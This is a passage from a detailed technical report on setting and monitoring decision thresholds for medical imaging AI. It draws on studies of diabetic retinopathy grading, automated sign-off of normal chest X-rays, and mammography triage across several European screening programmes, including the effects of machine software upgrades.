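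In the first worked example, adjudicating the 770 apparent errors would correct 285 labels and leave 15 real errors hidden, which would be enough to bring the referral rate back to 20% or less. In the second, reviewing the 400 visible errors would find none of the 100 shared errors. A random sample of 500 from the 8,000 images that the software decides alone would contain about six shared errors, from which the department could estimate that between 35 and 210 were hidden. With three specialists reading each image, these 900 reviews would take 2,700 readings, compared with 30,000 for the whole set.

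England's eye screening programme already takes a random sample of this kind. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), second graders reread all abnormal or ungradable images and a random 10% of normal ones. A proposal to replace the first grader with software would keep the 10% check. One reader can miss disease that a panel would find, so a smaller adjudicated sample would still be useful.

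AIMLab's *Multisource domain training with retinal expert-in-the-loop* uses selective review to improve training labels in six public retinal collections. A specialist regrades only the images whose labels conflict strongly with the model's output. This is a sensible use of the specialist's limited time for training data, but correcting test labels this way would bias the results in the model's favour.

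Graders can adjudicate without meeting. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, panels using an online tool gave grades that agreed closely with those from the standard procedure (kappa 0.92 to 0.96), and a checklist of features reduced the number of rounds they needed. Getting graders to apply the same convention takes longer. The two graders in *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* (2025) reached a kappa of 0.91 after eight consensus meetings.

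### Correcting for a known noise rate

If labels are flipped at random at a known rate, a department can correct its error counts without finding the individual mistakes. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

real error rate = (apparent error rate − η) / (1 − 2η)

The department applies the correction separately to referred and automated images. In the first worked example, 26.5% of referred images are apparent errors, and the correction reduces this to 25%, or 500 real errors. Among automated images, it reduces the apparent error rate from 3% to zero. Error recall at a 20% referral rate is therefore 100%, which is the true value.

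The calculation takes little effort, but it requires an estimate of the noise rate. Estimating a rate of about 3% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,100 adjudicated images. A small mistake in the estimate matters because real errors among automated decisions are rare. If the noise rate were 2% and the software were wrong on 1% of automated images, the apparent error rate would again be about 3%. A department that assumed 3% noise would conclude that the software had made no errors on those images, when it had made 80 in 8,000.

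The formula also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. In the study by Krause and colleagues, the majority grades were eight times as likely to be wrong for referable photographs as for the rest. A correction that used the overall error rate of 3.6% would subtract too little for referable photographs and too much for the others. Using a separate rate for each class would help, but it would not correct for errors that the software and the graders share.

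### Lowering the error-recall target

A department could instead accept that some apparent errors are label mistakes and set a lower target for the share of apparent errors it catches. In the first worked example, a target of 69% leads to a referral rate of 20% and catches every real error. This takes no expert time, but the department cannot know that 69% is the right target unless it has already measured the label errors.

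The lower target is also unsafe to use at another hospital. If that hospital's labels were perfectly accurate, a 69% target would let 155 of the 500 real errors through. Even at the original hospital, better grading would make the same target less safe, because a larger share of the apparent errors it let through would be real.

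## Normal chest X-rays and mammograms: thresholds fixed by sensitivity

In the sign-off workflow, software reports some scans as normal and people read the rest. A common way to set the threshold is to fix the sensitivity, which here means the share of diseased patients whose scans reach a human reader.

### Setting the cut-off

The method sets the threshold using only validation cases with the disease. A developer sorts these cases by score, from lowest to highest, and skips as many as the target sensitivity allows the software to miss. With 1,000 diseased cases and a target of 99%, the software may miss ten, so the threshold is the eleventh-lowest score. Healthy cases only determine how much reading the threshold saves.

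A change in disease frequency alone doesn't invalidate the threshold, but a change in severity can. The threshold depends on the few diseased cases with the lowest scores, which are probably early or subtle ones. A hospital with a higher proportion of early disease than the validation set would therefore miss a larger share of its diseased patients.

Even if new patients resemble the old ones, a threshold that misses exactly 1% of the validation cases is about as likely to miss more than 1% of future cases as less. Showing that sensitivity is at least 99% requires a margin. If the software misses none of n diseased cases, the lower 95% confidence bound on its sensitivity is the value s for which sⁿ = 0.05, or approximately

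lower bound = 1 − 3/n

A 99% target therefore requires about 300 diseased cases if none are missed, and a 99.9% target requires about 3,000. If one case is missed, the 99% target requires about 470 cases, and if two are missed, about 630.

The bound also holds if the developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among the sampled diseased patients, so that none of them is missed. This threshold would miss more than 1% of all diseased patients only if all 300 sampled cases scored above the cut-off that misses exactly 1%. The probability of that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

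In screening, 300 diseased cases take a long time to collect. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, found 2,033 cancers in 249,402 Danish screenings. At that rate, finding 300 cancers would take about 37,000 screenings. A separate guarantee for each scanner or patient group would require 300 cancers from each.

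### Unremarkable chest X-rays in Denmark

In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner, Müller and colleagues measured how much work different sensitivity targets would save. They used consecutive chest X-rays from 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. Two chest radiologists who could not see the software's output labelled 1,231 of them (62.8%) "remarkable", meaning abnormal, and the other 730 "unremarkable", a category that allowed minor findings from a predefined list.

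The software, a commercial product used outside its approved purpose, normally scores 85 findings separately. According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), the vendor put these scores on a common scale and used the highest as the score for the whole image. The table shows the results at three sensitivities. The number of missed X-rays and the last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

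| Sensitivity | Abnormal X-rays signed off | Unremarkable X-rays signed off | Share of all X-rays signed off | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 1 | 179 (24.5%) | 9% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | about 12 | 344 (47.1%) | 18% | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | about 24 | 385 (52.7%) | 21% | 5.9% |

Relaxing the sensitivity target from 99.9% to 99.0% saves 15 readings of unremarkable X-rays for each additional miss. Relaxing it further to 98.0% saves only three or four per additional miss. The evidence is weakest for the 99.9% target. With one miss in 1,231 abnormal X-rays, the lower 95% bound on sensitivity is about 99.6%, so the study cannot show that the strictest threshold would reach 99.9% on new patients.

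A sensitivity target gives every miss equal weight, but some misses are much worse than others. The original radiology reports described 158 abnormal X-rays as unremarkable, a sensitivity of 87.2%. Plesner and colleagues lowered the software's sensitivity to the same level, so it also missed 158. A chest radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the software or the original report.

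| Severity of the missed finding | Software | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (the radiologist would phone the referring doctor at once, for example) | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant (would expect some action) | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant (would expect no action) | 80 | 100 |

Only the difference in critical misses was statistically significant. Plesner thought that radiologists made fewer of them because they interpret findings in light of the patient's situation. A hospital that set the software only to match its radiologists' sensitivity would have roughly doubled the number of critical misses. To make no more critical misses than the radiologists' reports, the software had to operate at a sensitivity of 95.4% or higher.

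In one case, a tumour resembled pleural plaque (a usually harmless thickening of the lining of the lung). The radiology report mentioned it, and the patient was sent for a CT scan. The software would have signed off the X-ray at the 98% threshold but not at 99%.

### Other hospitals

The share of all X-rays that software can correctly sign off equals its specificity multiplied by the share of X-rays that are normal. The same group's earlier study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested ChestLink, Oxipit's sign-off product. At a sensitivity of 99.1%, ChestLink signed off 28.0% of normal X-rays, but only 28% of the 1,529 X-rays were normal, so it removed 7.8% of the workload. It removed 11.6% of the workload for outpatients, who more often have normal X-rays, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*.

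Oxipit also reports a Finnish primary-care study of 9,579 X-rays in which ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. About 48% of the X-rays were normal, so the software could have correctly signed off about 18% of them all. This share is near the low end of the 15–40% of daily reporting that Oxipit tells customers to expect, and the Danish result is below that range. Oxipit begins each installation by analysing the hospital's own past X-rays, which should give a better estimate than either study.

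A much larger prospective study in England found a similar workload figure. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran Annalise's software for a year at five NHS hospital sites without letting it affect patient care. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal. Its sensitivity was 97%, measured against labels that a language-processing program assigned to radiologists' reports.

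The published rates imply that about 750 of the X-rays the software called normal had abnormal reports. Experts found that 412 of the disagreements were labelling errors and 31 were clinically significant misses by the software. Those 31 misses are 0.05% of all X-rays, or 0.25% of those the software would have signed off. These figures exclude any disease that both the software and the radiologist missed.

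Results from other countries vary far more. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies in which software would have signed off between 15.0% and 99.8% of X-rays. Only two were prospective. In one, from a Singapore hospital, software signed off 28.6% of 20,944 X-rays with a sensitivity of 97.6%.

The 99.8% comes from an Indian study of about a million X-rays. According to counts that Vasilev and colleagues reconstructed, only 0.1% of the X-rays the system signed off as normal were abnormal. But those were 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal X-rays, so a third of patients with abnormalities would have received normal reports. The review's evidence doesn't support its general conclusion that such systems are ready for clinical practice, since it also rates five of the 11 studies as having a high risk of bias.

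### Which cancers count

For mammograms, measured sensitivity depends heavily on how researchers determine who had cancer. In the study by Kühl and colleagues, 27.4% of the cancers were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. At one threshold, the software flagged 79.1% of the cancers found at screening, 22.6% of interval cancers and 63.6% of all cancers. A developer who sets a threshold using only cancers found at screening leaves out the interval cancers, which include most of the cases that are hardest to see.

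*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes one of the most optimistic results, from a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. Sending only the higher-scoring mammograms to a radiologist could reduce human reading by about 70% and would miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening, a figure that excludes interval cancers. Across the triage studies in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, software removed between 20% and 70% of examinations.

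The largest set of figures comes from PRAIM, a German study of software from the company Vara, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The software tagged 262,055 of 461,818 examinations (56.7%) as normal, but radiologists still read them all. They sent some of these women for further tests, which confirmed 45 cancers.

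In the control group, where radiologists worked without the software, 25 of the 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged as normal led to a cancer diagnosis, about 2.2% of all cancers found in that group. In the group where radiologists used the software, 20 of the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal led to a cancer diagnosis, about 1.1% of the cancers found. Chance or differences between the groups may explain this gap, but radiologists may also look less closely at an examination tagged as normal. The control group therefore gives the better estimate of how many cancers would be missed if no radiologist read these examinations, though it too leaves out cancers that the radiologists overlooked.

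### One threshold for every patient group

A threshold that gives the right sensitivity on average can give different sensitivities for different patient groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* tests this with 133 models and 702,206 images from ten public collections. The researchers aimed for a sensitivity of 80%, so they set each model's threshold at the 20th percentile of its scores for diseased validation images. They then applied that threshold unchanged to every patient group and hospital.

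Only two of the hospitals, both American, recorded race. No model had a statistically significant racial difference in sensitivity at either hospital, but many did in false positive rate. At one hospital, 107 of 117 chest X-ray models had a significant difference, and the typical gap was 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, 54 models did, and the typical gap was 6.

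This doesn't show that sensitivity was equal. Most findings are present in a minority of X-rays, so there are fewer images from which to estimate sensitivity, and a real difference is harder to detect. At the first hospital, the median results for patients under 40 were far apart:

| Patients under 40 | Sensitivity | False positives per 100 X-rays without the finding |
|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 28 |
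| Hispanic or Latino | 50% | 13 |

Differences between men and women followed the same pattern. At the first hospital, the sex with fewer false positives also had the lower sensitivity in 102 of 117 models, compared with about 59 expected by chance. When the researchers averaged differences within hospitals, the sensitivity gap was significant in 28 to 43 models, depending on whether they also held age and X-ray beam direction fixed.

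Their explanation is that one group's scores are lower overall, for diseased and healthy patients alike, so a shared threshold is in effect stricter for that group. The figures for patients under 40 fit this well. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the sensitivity gap implies that Hispanic or Latino patients' scores are 0.52 standard deviations lower, and the gap in false positives implies 0.54.

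An 80% sensitivity target is much too low for sign-off, but the same shift would matter at a higher target. If the bell curves still fit that far into the tails, a threshold with 99% sensitivity for White patients would have about 96% sensitivity for Hispanic or Latino patients, missing nearly 4% of their disease instead of 1%.

The cause is unknown. Training the image networks on racially balanced data did not remove the gaps, and even an untrained network with random settings produced them. Age and the direction of the X-ray beam do not fully explain the gaps either, because 88 of the 117 models still had significant gaps in false positives when the researchers held both fixed within each hospital.

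Setting a separate threshold for each group can bring error rates closer together without retraining. If the only problem is a shift in scores, this equalises both sensitivity and specificity. For younger Hispanic or Latino patients in the table, a lower threshold would find more disease but roughly double the number of false positives.

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires enough patients with the disease in that group. A 99% sensitivity target needs 300 such patients, but the study's chest X-ray test data included only 552 Hispanic or Latino patients, with and without disease. Many hospitals don't record race, and patients whose race is missing or mixed would have no threshold of their own. Separate thresholds also cannot fully correct differences between age groups, because AUROC differed significantly with age in 64 of the 117 models. The researchers did not test group-specific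 thresholds.

A hospital could first try thresholds based on how and where staff take the image. In earlier work that the study cites, Lotter reduced a racial gap in missed disease by setting a separate threshold for each direction of the X-ray beam. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* sets separate thresholds for inpatients and outpatients. These thresholds require no record of race, and each group is larger than it would be if patients were grouped by race.

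Mammography machines also need this kind of check. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a shared threshold flagged 23.5% of examinations from Siemens machines but only 5.0% from Philips machines, so the Philips machines would have seemed to save the most work in a sign-off workflow. The software missed 16 of the 115 cancers found at screening, 12 of them on Philips machines. The published rates imply about 33 screen-detected cancers on Philips machines, so the software missed over a third of them, compared with 4 of about 82 on the other makes.

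### What regulators have authorised

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The company says this is the first such certification for breast imaging anywhere. The certificate is Class IIb under the EU's medical device rules, which MedTech Dive explains is for devices of medium to high risk. At least one radiologist must read every examination that the software does not classify as clearly normal.

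The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the certificate covers organised population screening, but not women with symptoms. Vara's announcement does not list the examinations excluded within screening, or give a threshold, a sensitivity target or the expected share of mammograms left unread by radiologists. The company cites PRAIM as evidence, but PRAIM tested software that supported radiologists who read every examination. Its 56.7% "normal" rate may therefore differ from the share of examinations that the certified product signs off.

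Vara says that thresholds can differ between sites. A monitoring system called ATMON sets each site's operating point, tracks changes in mammography machines, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if the signals it monitors move outside defined limits, which are not public. Vara lists the cancer detection rate among these signals, but missed cancers are slow to show up in it. A site that screens 10,000 women a year and normally finds 60 cancers would find 57 if the software signed off 5% of those cancers as normal, and chance alone typically changes the yearly count by about eight.

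The certificate allows European screening programmes to use the software where national guidelines permit it, but Vara does not expect them to adopt it immediately. The EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight of such devices applies only from August 2028, according to The Next Web.

ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays, has had Class IIb certification since 2022, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Sectra, a medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026. British hospitals cannot use ChestLink to issue unread reports because UK radiation rules require a human to sign the final report, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*.

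### The case for and against unread normals

The main argument for letting software sign off normal scans without a radiologist reading them is the shortage of radiologists. Nash and colleagues put the UK's shortfall at 30% and estimate that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Automated sign-off would give patients with normal scans faster results and leave radiologists more time for the other scans. Breast screening has even more normal scans to remove, since Vara estimates that about 97% of mammograms in European programmes are normal.

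Automated sign-off could increase the number of missed abnormal X-rays, even though, as supporters can also point out, radiologists miss disease too. In the Danish study, radiologists' reports missed 158 abnormal X-rays, and the software would have signed off about 12 as normal at the 99% threshold. Radiologists would still read the other X-rays and make most of the same mistakes, so the total could rise to as many as 170. It would fall only if radiologists used the time they saved to read more accurately.

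Radiologists might instead become less accurate. Nash and colleagues warn that reading only suspicious and difficult X-rays could tire radiologists and change their sense of what is normal. Trainees would also see fewer normal X-rays. Software that analyses only the image lacks the patient's history, and a smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even after a normal X-ray. There is also no established rule on who is responsible for the software's mistakes. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

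The hardest objection to answer is that nobody notices a miss when it happens. Hospitals normally find reporting errors by comparing one reader's conclusions with another's, but no radiologist reads the scans that software signs off. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of these scans.

The sample must be large because misses are rare. In the study by Storey and colleagues, 0.25% of the X-rays called normal contained a known clinically significant miss, so rereading 5% of them would uncover one or two such misses a year across all five sites. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, a hospital would have to reread about 600 X-rays and find no such miss. If the true rate were 0.25%, there would be a 78% chance of finding at least one miss among the 600, and the hospital would then have to reread more.

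For mammograms, rereading is even less practical. At the rate in PRAIM's control group, a radiologist would need to reread about 4,300 examinations tagged as normal to find one cancer. Most missed cancers would therefore be found only when a woman developed symptoms or attended her next screening, which in Denmark is two years later.

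## Breast screening in Scotland: a vendor's threshold and a software upgrade

In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested Mia, a commercial product from the British company Kheiron, on past mammograms from NHS Grampian, the public health service in north-east Scotland. Mia gives each woman's mammograms a score between 0 and 1, and under Kheiron's threshold a score of 0.1117 or higher meant recall. They found that this threshold flagged too many healthy women, an error that creates extra work immediately.

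The test covered 55,916 women screened between April 2016 and March 2019. The screening service, which used double reading, had recalled 5.0% of them, whereas Mia would have recalled 47.7%.

### A good ranking with the wrong cut-off

The service had found cancer in 450 of the women, a prevalence of 0.8%. At the supplied threshold, Mia had a sensitivity of 97.3% and a specificity of 52.7%, so the formula for the flagged share gives

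0.008 × 0.973 + 0.992 × 0.473 = 0.477

Only one in 61 of the women Mia flagged had a cancer that the service found.

Mia ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.95, so the failure was in the cut-off. If Mia had replaced one of the two readers, it would have disagreed with the other on at least 43% of women, because the first human reader flagged only about 5%. That many disagreements would have made arbitration unmanageable.

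Grampian's five mammography machines were all Hologic Selenia Dimensions models. Kheiron had set up Mia for several makes of machine, including an older Hologic model, but had never evaluated it on this one. Mia's European certification did not prevent the problem.

### Finding the upgrade

The researchers gave Kheiron a local validation set of 16,204 screens to correct the threshold. It included screens from 200 women with confirmed cancer and from 4,000 women whose next screening three years later was also clear. Kheiron used the set to choose a new threshold of 0.2938. University researchers then tested the new threshold in a secure database that the company could not access.

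Plotted month by month for each machine, Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the five, at a different date on each. Mia had not changed. The image headers, which are data stored with each mammogram about how the machine produced it, explained the jumps. Each one coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, received no upgrade during the study.

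| Machine software | Mia's monthly recall rate at 0.2938 | First human reader's monthly recall rate | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.7 | 8.3–13.2% | 3.8–6.9% | 0.2712 |
| Version 1.8 | 23.8–38.6% | 2.5–7.9% | 0.4319 |

The staggered dates make other causes unlikely, because a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at once. The first human reader's sensitivity and specificity also hardly changed after the upgrade.

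The upgrade does not explain why the supplied threshold failed initially, because only 10,256 of the 55,916 screens came after it. Even if Mia had flagged all of those at 0.1117, it must also have flagged at least 36% of the earlier screens to reach the overall rate of 47.7%. Grampian therefore had two separate problems, a threshold that did not suit its machines and a later change to the machines.

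Kheiron then set a threshold for each software version. The validation set contained too few post-upgrade cancers to give a stable result, so the researchers supplied 35 more, all from one machine. The first site threshold, 0.2938, lies between the two new ones, much closer to the one for version 1.7, as expected, since most of the images came from that version.

### The result and its price

The table compares the thresholds on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to set them. These included 303 cancers found at screening.

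| Reader | Women recalled | Recall rate | Cancers flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, supplied threshold | 21,929 | 48.3% | 298 | 98.3% | 52.1% |
| Mia, version-specific thresholds | 5,896 | 13.0% | 277 | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 2,446 | 5.4% | 261 | 86.1% | 95.2% |

The new thresholds avoided 16,033 recalls, but Mia no longer flagged 21 cancers, or one for about every 760 recalls avoided. Few screening programmes would refuse that trade-off. Mia still flagged 3,450 more women and 16 more cancers than the first human reader. The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance (p = 0.067), but the difference in recall rate could not.

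A recall rate of 13.0% is above the UK limit of 9%, but that limit applies to the final decision after arbitration. De Vries and colleagues concluded that Mia would work best alongside human readers.

The 91.4% also leaves out interval cancers. Mia flagged 47 of the 138 in the test data, so its sensitivity for all known cancers was lower, at 73%. Not all of those 47 flags would have led to an earlier diagnosis. Software that flags 13% of women at random would flag about 18 of the 138, and the readers could see no lesion on the mammogram in at least 15 of the 47 cases, even in hindsight.

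There is little evidence for the second threshold. The study contained only 66 screen-detected cancers from after the upgrade. If the 35 extra cancers came from that group, at most 31 remained to test the new threshold. If Mia had flagged 28 of those 31, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would have run from 74% to 98%.

### How often machines change

Upgrades like Grampian's are routine. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected image headers recorded between January 2023 and February 2024 from 498 mammography machines across the UK. Each of the seven models in the audit was running two to seven software versions. One medical physics department had records of 26 Hologic machines going back to 2011. Together, those machines ran two to six versions at any one time. One version stayed in use for ten years, while others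 disappeared after one or two years.

Many updates don't affect the images, but some change their contrast, the appearance of the skin edge or the X-ray dose. Hologic's version 1.10 raised the dose for small breasts. The audit attributes the Grampian jump to version 1.10, but the Grampian study reports a change from 1.7 to 1.8. Hospitals also choose their own settings. Some Siemens machines ran at 80% of the standard dose and others at 150%.

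A department can therefore check for upgrades without data on cancer outcomes, by reading the software version from the header of each new image. This check is incomplete, because processing settings can also vary. Mackenzie and colleagues found up to five combinations of settings within one group of Hologic versions, and they do not know whether these affect the images. Manufacturers store such settings in different places, often as codes with no published key. If an upgrade disrupts the reading software, the hospital cannot always reverse the upgrade.

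*Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers test their software on each relevant category of image, including different processing versions, or state clearly which categories it is valid for. With such a statement, Grampian would have known from the start that its machines were outside the tested range.

### GEMINI: the old thresholds in live use

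Grampian used Mia on current patients from February to October 2023, in a study called GEMINI. Kheiron recommended resetting the thresholds first, but time and governance constraints made this impossible. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the team used thresholds based on the earlier Grampian data and paused all changes to the mammography machines during the study.

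By then the machines were running version 1.10, and Mia had moved from version 2.0.1 to version 3. At the threshold used for live decisions, Mia flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in the earlier study. The researchers suggest that natural variation or the change in machine software caused the increase. With 10,889 women, sampling error alone would typically move a rate of 13% by only about 0.3 percentage points, so something had probably changed. The new version of Mia could also be responsible. The old thresholds still worked fairly well, but nobody could have known in advance that they would.

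All women received ordinary double reading. If the readers decided not to recall a woman whom Mia had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her case. They reviewed 1,345 women, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found.

The researchers also simulated using Mia to replace the second reader whenever Mia and the first reader both decide against recall. This use needs a more sensitive threshold than the extra review, because a cancer that the first reader misses gets no second human reading if Mia scores it below the threshold. Kheiron supplied six preset operating points, and the study used four, numbered from 1 (the highest cut-off) to 4 (the lowest). The table gives changes relative to routine double reading, from *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* and its supplement.

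| Use of Mia | Operating point | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review | 1 | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| Extra review (live) | 2 | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Replacing the second reader | 3 | no change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both | 3 and 2 | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

In the combined workflow, a woman whose score falls between the two cut-offs gets a second human reader but no extra review. At operating point 2, replacing the second reader would have missed one cancer that routine reading found, and at point 3 it would have missed none.

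The 31% saving assumes that one person does each extra review. With two reviewers it falls to 25%, and with three to 19%. The saving also comes from a simulation, and readers might behave differently if they knew that Mia was the only other reader. Mia could not read roughly a tenth of the examinations it received, so the benefit across a whole screening programme would be smaller. Interval cancers are not yet known because three years of follow-up were not available.

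### One threshold or three

Grampian had one model of mammography machine, but a screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen used three. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* compares a common threshold for all three models with a separate one for each. The software, iCAD's ProFound AI, scores mammograms from 0 to 100, and the researchers chose each threshold to maximise Youden's index. The sensitivities below include 15 interval cancers from the first year after screening.

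| Machine | Cancers | Own threshold | Flagged at common threshold (23) | Flagged at own threshold | Sensitivity at common threshold | Sensitivity at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 37 | 23.5% | 12.9% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| Philips | 35 | 16 | 5.0% | 8.4% | 65.7% | 77.1% |
| GE | 21 | 30 | 22.7% | 17.2% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| All | 130 | – | 18.6% | 12.7% | 83.8% | 85.4% |

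Separate thresholds cut the flagged share by almost a third, while the number of cancers flagged rose from 109 to 111. Most of the reduction came from the Siemens machines. On the Philips machines, the software flagged more women and four more cancers, but its sensitivity was still well below the 94.3% that double reading achieved there. The researchers suspect that iCAD had trained the software on too few Philips images, and they suggest that the software may be unsuitable for some machines at any threshold.

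These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers set and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms. They had too few cancers to split the data. On the GE machines, detecting or missing a single cancer changes sensitivity by almost five percentage points.

Separate thresholds also make scores harder for radiologists to interpret. A score of 20 is above the threshold on a Philips machine but well below it on a Siemens machine. A radiologist who reads images from both could dismiss a suspicious Philips mammogram because its score looks low. The programme's radiologists already discussed the cases of 6.3% of women in consensus meetings. Even with separate thresholds, the software flagged twice as many women.

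### Too few cancers for each threshold

Each additional threshold has to be checked on a separate set of cancers. The five Grampian machines each averaged about 3,700 screens and 30 screen-detected cancers a year. If the true sensitivity is about 90%, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes about 35 cancers, or 14 months of screening on one machine. Measuring it to within five points takes about 138 cancers, or more than four and a half years. Some Hologic versions in the UK audit were in use for much less time than that.

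Pooling machines with the same model and software shortens the wait, but such machines may still differ. With the version-specific thresholds, Mia's recall rate ranged from 11.9% to 15.5% across the five Grampian machines, a wider spread than chance would explain.

Nearly all screened women are healthy, so the share flagged is almost the same as the false positive rate, and a service can restore that rate after an upgrade without knowing who has cancer. The score-matching method of Roschewitz and colleagues, some of whom worked for Kheiron, does this for the whole range of scores, separately for each machine, and keeps the meaning of a given score the same across machines. In their tests, the method needed only 250 unlabelled cases from the new machine, a number an average Grampian machine would collect in three or four weeks. After their simulated sharpness update, matching on the previous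 two weeks of images quickly restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity.

This method assumes that cancer is about as common as before and that the software still ranks women equally well. A service could not tell from the flagged share or the matched scores if an upgrade had made cancers harder for the software to recognise, which may have happened on the Philips machines. It could reset its threshold quickly using unlabelled images, then check sensitivity as cancers accumulate. The next section covers simulated mismatches between makes of machine, and the later section on London describes a threshold that needed resetting soon after deployment.

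De Vries and colleagues doubt that most screening centres have the data or expertise to set thresholds themselves, and propose a national framework with shared datasets. A UK trial described in the University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?* is due to include 660,000 women and several AI products. At Grampian's detection rate, the trial would find about 5,300 cancers. The UK audit counted 36 combinations of machine model and software version, so there would be an average of almost 150 cancers for each combination, enough to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points. But the machines are spread very unevenly across these combinations. The audit found only seven Fujifilm machines, each running a different software version. If the trial had the same mix of machines, each of those versions would contribute about 11 cancers.

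## Breast screening in Sweden: thresholds set on an unrepresentative sample

Grampian learned that its threshold was wrong only by testing it on local mammograms. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) measured such errors by creating them deliberately. They built samples that misrepresented a screening population in a known way, set thresholds on those samples, and applied the thresholds to representative data.

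The study, called VAI.B, used mammograms from three Swedish regions, where women aged 40 to 74 attend screening about every two years. It included 7,790 examinations taken up to 36 months before a breast cancer diagnosis and 38,509 examinations of healthy women. Three commercial products, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, Vara and Therapixel's MammoScreen, scored every examination. The products are identified in the results only by number.

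For each mismatch, the researchers lowered the threshold until the software found as many cancers per 1,000 examinations as the radiologists' double reading had. They then applied this threshold unchanged to the representative data and compared the result with that of a threshold set on the representative data itself. Cancer was far more common in the samples than in real screening, so they counted each healthy woman many times to restore a realistic ratio.

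The table gives the range across the three products. Density runs from A (mostly fatty breasts) to D (the densest). In situ cancers have not grown into surrounding tissue.

| Sample used to set the threshold | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers from early years, healthy women from late years | −2.7% to +1.1% | −13% to +6% |
| Cancers from late years, healthy women from early years | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% |
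| Cancers in women over 55, healthy women of 55 or under | −0.2% to +3.8% | −0.2% to +19% |
| Cancers in women of 55 or under, healthy women over 55 | +16% to +27% | +95% to +160% |
| Density A and B only | +1.1% to +6.9% | +4% to +36% |
| Density C and D only | +8% to +16% | +44% to +80% |
| Density A, B and C only | +6.2% to +6.8% | +27% to +35% |
| Invasive cancers only | +7.9% to +9.3% | +38% to +42% |
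| In situ cancers only | −4.4% to +2.5% | −9% to +12% |
| Cancers from GE machines, healthy women from Philips | +12% to +20% | +59% to +137% |
| Cancers from Philips machines, healthy women from GE | −4% to −18% | −8% to −60% |
| Philips images only, threshold applied to GE | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| GE images only, threshold applied to Philips | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |

### A quiet failure and a loud one

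The make of the mammography machine had the largest effect. All three products separated cancers from healthy breasts better on Philips images than on GE images, and a threshold set on Philips images was too strict for GE images. The next table shows the consequences for one product, per 10,000 examinations that include 70 cancers.

| Images and threshold | Cancers flagged | False positives | Share of flags that were cancer |
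|---|---|---|---|
| GE images, GE threshold | 41 | 1,361 | 2.9% |
| GE images, Philips threshold | 29 | 297 | 8.8% |
| Philips images, Philips threshold | 41 | 418 | 8.9% |
| Philips images, GE threshold | 54 | 2,262 | 2.4% |

A department that used the Philips threshold on GE machines would see 77% fewer flags than with the right threshold, and the share of flags that turned out to be cancer would be three times as high. Both changes would look like improvements and would be visible within weeks. The software would also fail to flag 12 cancers that it would have flagged with the right threshold, and any that another reader did not catch would come to light over the following years. Even a careful audit might not reveal the loss, because a yearly count of 41 cancers typically varies by about six by chance. For the least affected product, the loss was 13%, or about five cancers in 41.

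Some services might accept this exchange, which spares about 87 false positives for each cancer lost. The danger is that nobody has chosen it.

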